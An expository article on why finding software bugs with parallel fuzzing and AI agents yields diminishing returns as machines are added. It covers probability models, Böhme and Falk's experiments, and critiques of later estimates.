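# Diminishing returns from scaling parallel fuzzing and automated vulnerability search

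## How automated vulnerability search works and what adding machines means

Automated vulnerability search uses computers instead of human reviewers to find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Fuzzing, a long-established form, involves running a program on very large numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes or other faults. In a newer form, an AI agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files and running code, searches the program's source code for a flaw. Both forms can run on one machine or on many at once. Extra machines cost money, so it matters how many more bugs a thousand machines find in a day than one machine does.

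Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that each new bug requires exponentially more machines, so a fuzzer running on a thousand times as many machines finds fewer than a thousand times as many bugs. To understand this finding and ask whether it carries over to AI agents, we first need to define "bug" and "machine", which both have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech.

### The fuzzing loop

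Suppose the target is a program that opens image files. The tester supplies a few valid images, which form the starting corpus (the stored inputs from which the fuzzer makes new ones). The fuzzer then repeats a short cycle, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, write out in general form:

1. Pick an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate it, for instance by overwriting a few bytes with random values.
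3. Run the program on the result and note which parts of the code execute.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed, save the input as a record of the crash. Then start again.

The cycle stops at a time limit or when the fuzzer meets some goal. A campaign is one such run against one target within a fixed budget. Coverage is the share of the program's code that the inputs have executed so far.

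Fuzzers usually mutate only a small part of each file, because a thoroughly scrambled file fails the program's first checks and exercises almost none of the code behind them. The sample fuzzer in *Fuzzing*, a review article (Godefroid, 2020), overwrites at most about one byte in a thousand. Testers also tend to build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report an error as soon as the program misuses memory. Without one, many memory errors go unnoticed, because reading slightly past the end of an array, for example, often does no visible harm.

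A fuzzer that follows all five steps is a greybox fuzzer; AFL is a popular example. A blackbox fuzzer gets no coverage information and observes only whether the program crashed. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the program's logic to work out what conditions an input must meet to take each path through the code (symbolic execution), then uses a solver to compute an input that meets them.

Böhme (2023) compared the three in a talk, using a toy program that reads four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". A whitebox fuzzer can identify the program's five possible paths, and if it tries them in random order, it needs about three inputs on average to trigger the crash. A blackbox fuzzer that draws each character at random from 256 values needs about 256⁴ inputs, or 4.3 billion.

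The greybox fuzzer builds the four-character string one correct character at a time. It starts from a random string and changes one random character to one random value, so each try has a 1/4 × 1/256 chance of putting a "b" in first place, and success takes about 1,024 tries. The new string reaches new code, so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Only one of the two strings in the corpus is now useful, so getting the "a" takes about 2,048 tries. The last two characters take about 3,072 and 4,096 tries, for a total of roughly 10,000 inputs.

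Fewer inputs need not mean less time, though. Böhme's machine generates the 4 billion random strings in 6.3 seconds, so a solver that takes longer than that to produce its three inputs is slower than random guessing. Godefroid uses an example with the same odds, a flaw that only one 32-bit number triggers, and concludes that random fuzzing will never find it in practice. The two views can be reconciled because how much a machine can search in a day depends heavily on how fast the target runs. A toy program runs in about a billionth of a second, but at a thousandth of a second per run, the same number of guesses would take fifty days.

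### How an AI agent searches

An AI agent makes far fewer attempts than a fuzzer and puts much more work into each. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, writes an input to test it and checks the result. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe running such searches at the AI company Anthropic. They put the target program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt amounting to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read, ran and debugged the program as it saw fit, then either wrote a bug report or stated that it had found nothing.

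Google Project Zero, a group of security researchers at Google, published extracts from one such search in 2024. Its agent, Big Sleep, was examining a recent change to the code of the database engine SQLite. It suspected that the changed code mishandled certain query conditions, and it adapted a test that came with the change. The test did not run because it relied on a module that this build of SQLite lacked. The agent found a built-in substitute in the code and wrote a new query that used it. The query crashed the program, but through a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for. The agent explained the bug precisely only after the crash, as one function's failure to handle a special value of −1.

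The researchers then tried to find the same bug with AFL, but 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing missed it. Coverage was a poor guide because an input could run the faulty code without coming closer to the crash. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, could not have found the bug with any number of machines. Its harness, the code that feeds inputs to the part of a program under test, left out the extension that contained the bug.

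A language model can easily produce hypotheses about flaws, but some of them are false. *Revelio* (2026), a system for finding memory errors, therefore searches broadly for plausible flaws first, then has an agent test each one by trying to build an input that makes a sanitizer report a failure. If every attempt fails, the system moves on to the next hypothesis. For an agent, effort means the number of attempts or the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may process or write in one run.

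### Crash, bug, vulnerability, exploit

A crash happens when the program stops on a particular input. A bug is the mistake in the code that causes the crash. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to break security, and an exploit is a working method for doing so.

Finding a weakness and building an exploit for it are separate abilities, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that an attacker needs both. Carlini and colleagues report a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that illustrates the difference. The mistake entered the code in 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it sixteen years later. A specially built video makes the decoder write outside its own memory and crash, but the researchers doubt that anyone could easily turn this into a working exploit.

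Some vulnerabilities never cause a crash. If a login page lets in a user without a password, the program runs normally and a sanitizer detects nothing. Fuzzers mostly miss such logic bugs. An AI agent can find them by comparing what the code does with what its authors evidently intended, but there is no crash to confirm the finding, so someone has to judge the report by other means. Most of the numbers in this field therefore cover bugs that crash programs or corrupt memory.

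### Counting distinct bugs

A single bug can crash a program on thousands of different inputs, so the number of crashes a fuzzer finds is a poor measure of how many bugs it has found until someone removes the duplicates. Klees and colleagues sensibly propose that two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. But the fix usually doesn't exist yet when testers count bugs, so they fall back on rules of thumb.

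AFL's coverage-based rule treats a crash as unique if its input took a branch that no earlier crashing input had taken, or skipped one that all earlier crashing inputs had taken. Stack hashing, another popular rule, compares the chain of function calls active when the program failed. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, notes that stack hashing assumes similar crashes come from similar bugs, and that its authors knew of no direct test of this assumption.

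Klees and colleagues ran such a test. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility for programmers, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique. They then ran every input on 812 successive versions of the program to see which code change made each crash disappear. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

Stack hashing did better, with 595 supposedly distinct crashes for the nine bugs, but it also sometimes treated different bugs as the same one. About 16% of the hashes matched more than one bug. One bug, which only two inputs had triggered, had no hash of its own, so the method would have discarded it as a duplicate.

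These errors matter a great deal when more machines are added. In the cxxfilt data, one bug accounted for 31,103 of the crashing inputs and another for two. More machines running the same fuzzer will mostly produce more crashes from the common bugs, and a rule that fails to recognize duplicates will count some of those crashes as new bugs. The number of "unique crashes" can therefore keep rising even when the search has found nothing new for days.

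### Sooner, or more?

Böhme and Falk use "machines" as shorthand for the number of inputs a fuzzer generates per minute. Doubling the machines doubles the inputs, and any useful input one machine finds is immediately available to all the others. In this idealised model, a thousand machines working for a day achieve the same as one machine working for a thousand days. Real fleets lose some of their effort to coordination, so the model overstates what large numbers of machines can do.

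The question "How much do more machines help?" can mean either how much sooner the search finds a fixed set of bugs or how many additional bugs it finds by a fixed deadline.

A hundred machines find the bug in Böhme's toy program a hundred times faster than one, cutting the expected wait for the "bad!" crash from 6.3 seconds to 63 milliseconds. They find no additional bugs, because the program contains only one. Real programs contain more, some easy to hit and others very hard, so how many additional bugs the extra machines find depends on what is left to find.

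A discovery curve plots the number of distinct bugs found against the effort spent. For a typical search, the curve climbs steeply at first, while the search finds the easy bugs, and then flattens as more of the effort goes into finding the same bugs again. The invented figures below show three shapes the curve might take for a search in which one machine finds ten bugs in a day.

| Machines | Bugs in proportion to machines | Three more bugs per doubling | Close to saturation |
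|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| 32 | 320 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 40 | 12 |

A search is saturated when more effort with the same method finds almost nothing new. With 1,024 machines the three cases differ by a factor of several hundred, but with two machines they are so close that random variation between runs could easily make one look like another in a short experiment on a real program.

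The table is hard to plot on an ordinary horizontal axis because making room for 1,024 machines squeezes the first three rows into a sliver at the left. Researchers therefore often use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the effort by the same amount, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The middle column then becomes a straight line whose slope is the yield per doubling, the number of new bugs found each time the total effort doubles. The proportional column curves upwards ever more steeply, and the saturated column is flat. Each doubling requires as much additional effort as all the effort before it, even though a straight line on this graph can look like steady progress.

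The distinction matters for claims about large numbers of AI copies, meaning many running instances of one model. Multiplying what one copy finds in a day by the number of copies assumes that finds grow in proportion to copies, as in the proportional column. Carlini and colleagues did not rely on that assumption and told each copy to concentrate on a different file, partly so that the copies would not find the same bug hundreds of times.

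Researchers working independently also find the same bugs. The Linux kernel documentation says to treat any bug found with AI help as public, because such bugs tend to be found by several researchers at once, often on the same day. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that the kernel's December rules rest on the same premise. When researchers are racing to find the same bugs, extra copies can still be worth a lot because they determine who finds a bug first. For an attacker who needs a flaw that defenders have not already found and fixed, the value of another thousand copies depends on the detection rate of each remaining bug, which is the chance that a single attempt reveals it.

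## Why random search slows down: the probability theory

Probability theory predicts how quickly bug discovery slows, and so how many new bugs extra machines should find. Both depend heavily on how much the bugs' detection rates differ.

### Bugs as species

The standard model comes from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest catches the common species again and again but misses many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this model to fuzzing, treating each generated input as a caught insect and each bug as a species. The model also covers other discoveries, such as a branch of the code that no earlier input had executed.

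Suppose that each input reveals bug i with probability pᵢ, its detection rate. One input misses the bug with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every bug in the program gives the number of distinct bugs that n inputs find on average:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

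Machines and time affect the formula only through the number of inputs tried, so extra machines and extra time have the same effect. If one machine misses a bug in a day with probability q, two machines both miss it with probability q², as does one machine running for two days. The formula also works for AI agents if their runs are independent, with n as the number of runs and pᵢ as the chance that a single run reveals bug i.

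### The curve for a single bug

Take a bug that one machine has a 1% chance of finding in a day.

| Machines | Chance of finding the bug in a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 7.7% |
| 32 | 27.5% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 128 | 72.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% |
| 512 | 99.4% |

At first, doubling the machines almost doubles the chance of finding a given bug, just as a second lottery ticket doubles the chance of winning. Later doublings raise the chance by a smaller factor, because some of the extra inputs hit a bug that the search has already found. In Böhme and Falk's example, rolling six dice instead of one makes at least one six only four times as likely.

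A hundred machines hit this bug once a day on average, but they hit it two or three times on some days and not at all on about 37% of days. Their chance of finding it on any given day is therefore about 63%, or 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718. On a logarithmic axis, the curve gets steeper up to this 63% point and then flattens towards 100%.

Raising the chance of finding a particular bug from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many machines, which is between four and five doublings. Over a range of millions of machines, that rise looks almost like a step, with the search nearly always missing the bug below some number of machines and nearly always finding it a little above that number. If a program had only one undiscovered bug and it was very rare, a searcher with ten times the machines would have almost ten times the chance of finding it.

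### Adding up many bugs

Now suppose that a program has 1,000 bugs and that each has the same 1% chance. One machine finds 10 of them in a day, 100 machines find 634 and 512 machines find 994. The search slows down because added machines mostly find bugs that others have already found, just as a collector's later packs of baseball cards contain mostly duplicates. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. A collector who has 999 of 1,000 equally common cards needs another 1,000 draws, on average, to find the last one.

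The baseball card analogy that Böhme and Falk use only partly explains why new bugs take so much more computation to find. If all bugs had the same detection rate, the search would find almost all of them within a few doublings of computation. For the slowdown to continue over twenty doublings, detection rates must differ by factors of thousands or millions.

Böhme and Falk simulated such a case. For each of 1,000 bugs, they drew a random number X between 0 and 32, with every value equally likely, and gave one machine a probability of 2^−X of finding the bug within the time budget. That probability is one in two for X = 1, about one in a thousand for X = 10, and one in 4.3 billion for X = 32. Each of the 32 halvings of the detection rate therefore contains about 31 bugs. Putting these rates into the formula for S(n) gives the following averages, rounded to whole bugs.

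| Machines | Bugs found | New bugs from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | |
| 2 | 68 | 23 |
| 4 | 94 | 26 |
| 8 | 123 | 29 |
| 16 | 152 | 30 |
| 32 | 183 | 31 |
| 1,024 | 339 | 31 |
| 1,048,576 | 651 | 31 |

With each doubling of the number of machines, the search becomes likely to find about 31 more bugs. The individual bugs' rising probabilities of being found overlap, and together they form an almost straight line on a logarithmic axis. The first few doublings yield less because the simulation has no bugs with X below 0. The line stays straight until there are hundreds of millions of machines and few bugs remain.

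Böhme and Falk describe each bug in this setting as about half as likely to turn up as the next most common one. That would fit a program with 32 bugs, where a doubling finds about one. With 1,000 bugs, each is only about 2% less likely to turn up than the next most common one. Both cases give equally straight lines, but the effort needed to find the next bug is very different.

### What "exponential cost" means

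If every doubling yields k new bugs, the next k bugs cost as much as everything spent so far. To find just one more, the searcher must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/k). After a budget of B, the next bug therefore costs about

B × (2^(1/k) − 1)

With k = 1, this is 100% of B. With k = 4 it is 19%, and with k = 31 only about 2%. "Exponential" means that the effort required grows by a constant percentage from each bug to the next, like compound interest. It doubles with each bug only when k = 1.

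Even at 2%, the next bug soon takes far more machine time to find than the average bug. In the simulated program, 32 machines find 183 bugs in a day, an average of about 0.17 machine-days per bug, and the next bug takes about 0.7 machine-days. With 1,024 machines, the average is 3 machine-days, but the next bug takes 23. Someone who judged the search by its average would keep paying for machines long after new bugs were no longer worth the money.

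The yield also depends on what the searcher counts. If only one bug in ten is a vulnerability, and vulnerabilities are equally common among hard-to-find and easy-to-find bugs, then 31 bugs per doubling becomes about 3 vulnerabilities, and finding the next one takes about 25% of B instead of 2%. *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing* (Zhao and Liu, 2016) gives some support for that assumption. It reports 363 distinct bugs found by fuzzing Linux programs, with no strong link between how easily the fuzzer found a bug and how exploitable an automatic tool rated it. Yields from separate programs add up, so a hundred similar targets give a hundred times the yield of one.

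Böhme and Falk also consider a scenario with a much lower yield, in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million and finds five. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so the yield is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, and finding the next bug would take about one and a half times as much fuzzing as Google has already done. Once Google has fixed the five, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds anything at about 15% or less. That seems too low, because a constant yield per doubling implies 0.75 bugs on average from doubling Google's 2.5 million machines, which gives slightly better than even odds of finding at least one.

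### When the yield itself rises or falls

The yield stays constant only if each halving of the detection rate contains the same number of bugs, and nothing guarantees this in a real program. In a more general model, the discovery rate (new bugs per unit of further effort) falls as t^−α, where t is the effort already spent and a larger α means a faster decline. Whether α is above or below 1 makes a great difference in the long run.

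| Exponent | Total number of bugs found | Yield of each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, for instance 3 | Approaches a fixed limit | A quarter of the previous doubling's yield |
| Exactly 1 | Grows as the logarithm of t | The same each time |
| Below 1, for instance 0.4 | Grows as t^0.6 | About 1.5 times the previous doubling's yield |

When α is above 1, the yields shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Rare bugs still exist, but each successive halving of the detection rate contains fewer of them. Every real program has a finite number of bugs, so every search must eventually reach this case.

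A flat curve does not reliably show that a search has reached this stage. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014), a blog post by one of its data scientists, shows why with a program that has two groups of bugs, one much rarer than the other. Early in the campaign, the rare group adds too little to the curve to be noticed, so the curve seems to level off at the size of the common group. Only a much longer campaign reveals the rest. The post concludes that no method of extrapolation can predict the final total from the early part of a curve.

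When α equals 1, the result is the straight line in Böhme and Falk's simulation. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that large programs tend towards this case. Testing has already removed the bugs with high detection rates, and some bugs are so rare that they almost never appear in practice. For the bugs in between, they derive a distribution with about the same number of bugs between any detection rate and half that rate, so the chance that the next test fails declines in proportion to 1/t. Software meant to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

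Their argument fits older data on commercial software failures, but only for bugs with low detection rates, where Brady and colleagues report that the 1/t pattern held. Among easier bugs, the number of bugs grew faster as the detection rate fell, which corresponds to an α of about 0.5. The total found would then grow as the square root of the effort at first and as its logarithm later, so a single exponent need not describe a whole campaign.

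With α below 1, each doubling of effort finds more new bugs than the last, although the number found per machine still falls. With α = 0.4, doubling the effort increases the total number of bugs found by about 52%. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a doubling raises the chance of finding any one bug by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. On average, a doubling therefore can't find more than a quarter of all the bugs in the program.

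### Faster searchers and more creative ones

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used this model to ask whether better automated search would help attackers or defenders. They wrote the discovery rate as R = C·t^−α, where C sets the initial rate and α reflects how quickly the searcher runs out of new bugs. A searcher with a large C is fast. They called a searcher with a small α "creative" because it keeps finding bugs after the easy ones are gone.

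They took one set of values from fuzzing and another from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outside researchers to report flaws. For fuzzing, they used Zhao and Liu's experiments and an α between 2 and 4. An 18-day campaign against FFmpeg gave an estimated C of about 85 per week, which corresponds to an α of 3. For the bug bounty researchers as a group, C was about 6 and α about 0.4.

With these values, the fuzzer finds bugs much faster at first, but its discovery rate drops below the humans' in the third week. It finds about 36 bugs in 18 days and would never find more than about 43. The humans find roughly 100 in the first year and 420 in ten years. With ten times as many attempts in the same time, the fuzzer would reach its limit sooner, while the humans would find about four times as many bugs.

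From this, Lohn and Jackson's policy report of the same name concluded that faster fuzzing helps defenders, because before releasing a program they can find and fix most of the vulnerabilities a fuzzer would reveal. More creative systems might do more harm than good, because they would keep finding new vulnerabilities after release, when attackers can exploit them and defenders have to patch every affected machine. The report therefore recommended developing tools for speed rather than creativity. Lohn and Jackson described their models as highly uncertain and hoped mainly that the models would make people state their assumptions.

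One of those assumptions looks mistaken, because the two values of α measure different things. Zhao and Liu ranked the bugs from most to least common and modelled how the detection rate falls from one rank to the next, with exponents from 2.21 for FFmpeg to 3.53 for an image converter. In Lohn and Jackson's formula, α describes how the discovery rate falls over time.

After n inputs, a fuzzer has found most of the bugs whose detection rate is above about 1/n. If the rate falls as the cube of the bug's rank, the number of such bugs grows as the cube root of n, so eight times the machines find twice as many bugs. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) derives the same relation for the number of different words in a growing text. Ranking exponents of 2 to 4 therefore correspond to α between 0.5 and 0.75 in Lohn and Jackson's formula.

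This puts the fuzzers below 1 as well. They slow down faster than the humans, but there is no longer a limit of 43 bugs or a sharp divide in which only the machines run out. The corrected values are also rough. Zhao and Liu could rank only the bugs they had found, so they couldn't properly test whether their formula fitted the rest, and it made poor predictions for one of their six main programs.

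The human figure also has problems. It comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), which measured how weekly discoveries declined after launch in 35 public bounty programs. Researchers tend to leave for newly launched programs, so some of the decline reflects less searching, and α per hour of work may be below 0.4. On the other hand, companies often change their products, which adds new bugs to find. Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given program. What Lohn and Jackson call creativity may therefore come largely from having many different people search.

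### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for S(n) assumes that the program doesn't change, that each bug has a fixed detection rate, and that the inputs are independent draws. The first assumption doesn't hold for software under development. Fixing a bug removes it from the sum, and new code adds bugs with their own rates, some of them high. A search that has nearly stopped finding bugs in one version can therefore find them faster in the next without more machines.

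Detection rates also depend on the search method. Microsoft describes a common experience in which a sophisticated fuzzer runs for millions of inputs until it seems to have exhausted a program, and then someone writes a new fuzzer in five lines of code that finds many more bugs. The SQLite bug that Big Sleep found had a detection rate of zero for OSS-Fuzz, whose harness left out the faulty extension. A saturated curve thus shows that one method has run out of bugs, and a different method may start a new curve.

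The assumptions of fixed rates and independent draws are nearly exact for a blackbox fuzzer that doesn't adjust its method as it runs. A greybox fuzzer breaks both by design, because each input it adds to the corpus makes nearby bugs easier to hit. In Böhme's "bad!" program, the chance that the next input causes the crash rises about a millionfold, to 1 in 4,096, once the corpus contains a string whose first three letters are correct. Each draw depends on what earlier draws found, so doubling the machines is equivalent to doubling the time only if all of them share new inputs immediately.

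Rising rates can produce sudden jumps in a discovery curve. Böhme ran AFL on an image library and counted the different paths it found through the code. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the count seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then it surged, reaching 4,944 after twelve hours. Earlier in the campaign, statement coverage was 83% after fifteen minutes, compared with the 72% forecast from the first ten minutes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests comparing such forecasts with the fuzzer's later results, so that testers can correct for the error during the campaign.

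The jumps become smaller and less frequent as a campaign goes on. Eventually a greybox fuzzer cycles through the same corpus for hours, and later for days, without adding to it. The rates then hardly change, and the fuzzer behaves like a blackbox fuzzer that mutates a fixed set of files. In the same campaign, Böhme's forecasts of statement coverage from the first hour onwards were all within one percentage point of the actual figures, even for a full day ahead.

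## Experiments that scaled a single fuzzer

In theory, the yield per doubling can rise, fall or stay constant, depending on how many rare bugs a program contains. Böhme and Falk measured it by running two popular greybox fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They summarized the results in three empirical laws, which their data support to very different degrees.

### The design

The two fuzzers were AFL, which runs a whole program from the command line, and LibFuzzer, which tests a smaller unit of code through a harness and stops as soon as it finds a crash.

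| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 with known vulnerabilities | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 5 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours | 10 |
| The XML library libxml2 | AFL | 90 days | 10 |

Together, the runs took more than four years of processor time, more than half of it on libxml2. The paper's only count of vulnerabilities comes from the runs on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, which took about 125 days.

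Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer on one processor core in each experiment and simulated larger fleets by dividing the time of each discovery by the number of machines. If a run found a bug after 80 minutes, they assumed that eight machines would have found it after ten. A six-hour run can therefore represent eight machines working for 45 minutes, and a 90-day run can represent 2,880 machines, also for 45 minutes.

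For the 25 programs, they counted how many of the known vulnerabilities LibFuzzer had triggered by a given time. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, they counted how many runs had crashed. They also tracked coverage, which grows in thousands of small steps and so gives a smoother curve than a count of a few bugs.

### Three laws

According to the first law, doubling the number of machines adds at most a constant number of new discoveries by a fixed deadline. Within eight minutes, 32 machines found about four more vulnerabilities across the 25 programs than one machine. A straight line on a logarithmic axis accounted for 97.26% of the variation in the counts (its R²). Within one minute, 256 machines found up to eight more than one machine, and the R² was 98.56%.

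These figures imply that each doubling of effort yields 0.8 to 1 vulnerability across the whole set of programs. At 0.8, finding the next vulnerability takes a further 1.4 times or so the effort already used.

Coverage grew in a similar way. In the OSS-Fuzz programs, straight lines fitted both the number of crashed runs and coverage with an R² above 98%, though only over a range of one to eight machines. In the programs with known vulnerabilities, the average R² was 96.9% for branch coverage and 98.1% for a finer measure that also accounts for how often each branch executes.

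The second law concerns speed. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find a certain number of the known vulnerabilities, and 512 machines found the same number in under a minute. The 512 machines also crashed 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs in under a minute, which took one machine almost six hours.

The third law describes the chance of finding one particular bug. Böhme and Falk calculated the share of the 20 runs that found each vulnerability within 20 seconds, for up to about a thousand machines. In c-ares, a networking library, one machine found the vulnerability in all 20 runs. In two other programs, no number of machines in that range found it. For most of the remaining vulnerabilities, plotting the share against the number of machines gave the S-shaped curve that theory predicts for a blackbox fuzzer. Adding the curves for the individual bugs reproduced the straight line of the first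 law.

All three laws assume that the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, commenting on the findings, pointed out that better ways of mutating inputs can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude.

### Programs that broke the pattern

The AFL results were less regular. In three of the six programs, the number of inputs that AFL added to its corpus rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of machines (a linear fit had an R² above 97%). In the other three, each doubling added fewer inputs than the one before. Coverage growth mostly slowed in the same way. In wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

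Libxml2 departed from the line in the opposite direction. Its coverage suddenly began to climb faster, so Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months. The longer curve had two phases, each almost perfectly straight (R² above 99%), and a forecast based on the first would have missed the second.

The first law's wording, "only linearly more new species or less", covers programs like wireshark but not a jump like the one in libxml2, where the yield per doubling rose partway through the search.

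### How much the data can support

The second law follows from the experiment's design, because dividing every discovery time by 512 makes every discovery happen 512 times sooner. These runs therefore don't test the law, though it is still a reasonable description of machines that work together perfectly.

The first law shows that a single fuzzer's discoveries slow down roughly with the logarithm of the time it has run. This applies to a fleet only under the idealised model of perfect sharing, so Böhme and Falk describe their estimates as a lower bound on the resources needed to find new bugs with real machines.

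Another limitation is that LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so neither bug measure includes a second bug from the same run. The straight line for vulnerabilities therefore describes how much the difficulty of finding a first crash varies from one program to another. It doesn't show how quickly a search runs out of bugs within one program, which someone attacking a particular browser or operating system would need to know. Only the coverage curves follow a single program through a long series of discoveries.

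The vulnerability count is also small, and a high R² is weak evidence that a discovery curve is straight. Each point includes all earlier discoveries, so the curve never falls, and a straight line fits many rising curves well. If the number of bugs found grew as the cube root of the number of machines, as Zhao and Liu's experiments roughly implied, each doubling would find 26% more new bugs than the previous one. A straight line fitted to bugs found against the number of doublings, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 machines, would still have an R² of 97.3%, the same as for the real vulnerability counts.

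If both curves rise by four bugs between 1 and 32 machines, then by 1,024 machines the straight line has risen by eight and the cube-root curve by about 17. Böhme and Falk have published their data, so other researchers can compare such alternatives. With only about four additional vulnerabilities to fit, though, the comparison is unlikely to show clearly which curve fits better.

OSS-Fuzz projects come with a corpus of starting inputs, but LibFuzzer often stopped reaching new code soon after it started with them, so Böhme and Falk removed these inputs. They also left out programs that crashed or became saturated within a few minutes. The OSS-Fuzz curves therefore describe a search that starts from scratch, when there is still plenty to find.

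*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) compared the number of functions covered in 138 OSS-Fuzz projects, which Google fuzzes continuously, with the number five months earlier. It had not increased in 72% of the projects, and the median increase in the rest was just over 2%. For software like this, the next doubling could yield far less than the 2020 curves suggest.

Chance is a smaller problem. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* that a fuzzer's results vary between runs even under tightly controlled conditions, and that researchers often use too few repetitions to compare fuzzers reliably. Four runs per program would be too few to say much about any one OSS-Fuzz program, but much of the variation cancels out in a total over 263 programs. Chance affects the AFL curves more, because each describes a single program. Averaging ten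 runs that jump at different times can also produce a gradual rise that no single run followed.

### The attacker in the introduction

Böhme and Falk open their paper with the example of an attacker who has twice as many machines as Google's 2.5 million. They put the attacker's chance of finding another critical bug at about 15% or less, which is wrong. A straight line implies an average of 0.75 bugs, and so a chance of at least 53% if the bugs turn up independently of one another.

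The 15% that the paper presents as a probability is likely a share. Google found its last five bugs over 6.6 doublings. One doubling is 15% of that, so at the same rate it should yield 15% of the five bugs, or 0.75 of a bug. The yield would have to fall to about a fifth of that level for the chance of finding any bug to be only 15%.

Even 53% is too low if the attacker's inputs are independent of Google's. The figure of 0.75 includes only what 5 million machines find beyond what 2.5 million find, as if half of the attacker's machines repeated Google's search exactly. With fresh random inputs, all 5 million add to the search. The combined effort rises from 2.5 million machine-months to 7.5 million, or 1.6 doublings, so the attacker finds 1.2 bugs on average and has about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

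This correction hardly changes the paper's other estimate, that an attacker with 250 million machines would find about five bugs. The example therefore still shows that a hundredfold advantage brings only a few bugs, but its suggestion that an attacker with a twofold advantage would probably find nothing is wrong.

### Week-long campaigns

*Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage and colleagues, is the closest thing to a replication, and it plots coverage over much longer periods. Its data come from week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of processor time in total. The campaigns are from FuzzBench, a platform that Google and fuzzing researchers developed for comparing fuzzers. They used the starting inputs that the projects provide, which removes one of the main objections to the earlier study.

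FuzzBench records coverage every 15 minutes, so a week spans more than nine doublings of effort, compared with three in the earlier OSS-Fuzz curves. Coverage rose in a straight line on a logarithmic time axis for 22 programs, and after the first hour for seven more. This kind of curve appears to level off on a linear time axis, but only jsoncpp, a JSON library, showed any sign of reaching a ceiling. The published counts don't cover the other two programs.

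This is good evidence that coverage often grows logarithmically for at least a week. It isn't fully independent, because Böhme worked on both studies. It also again comes from running fuzzers for longer, not on more machines, and it doesn't establish whether the number of bugs found follows the same curve as coverage.

The shape of a coverage curve is an uncertain guide to the shape of a bug curve, because coverage may not reliably identify the fuzzer that finds the most bugs. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found that fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs. But the ranking by coverage agreed only moderately with the ranking by bugs found (correlation 0.49).

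In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine fuzzers on 18 benchmarks and argued that both coverage and bug counts often lead to inconsistent conclusions. They proposed measuring the share of all inputs that trigger a bug instead. This share includes repeated crashes from bugs the fuzzer has already found, so it doesn't measure how quickly the fuzzer finds new ones. The evidence for the first law's claim about vulnerabilities therefore still comes mainly from the original 25 programs.

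### Predicting the ceiling

If testers knew how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach, they would know how much they could still gain by adding machines. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest, and they base their estimates on the rarest species in the sample. If many species have been seen exactly once, many more probably haven't been seen at all.

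One common formula, Chao2, estimates the number of undiscovered species as approximately f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If 100 species have been seen once and 50 twice, the estimate is 100 undiscovered species. In fuzzing, the species are pieces of code and the samples are inputs, or groups of inputs from the same short period.

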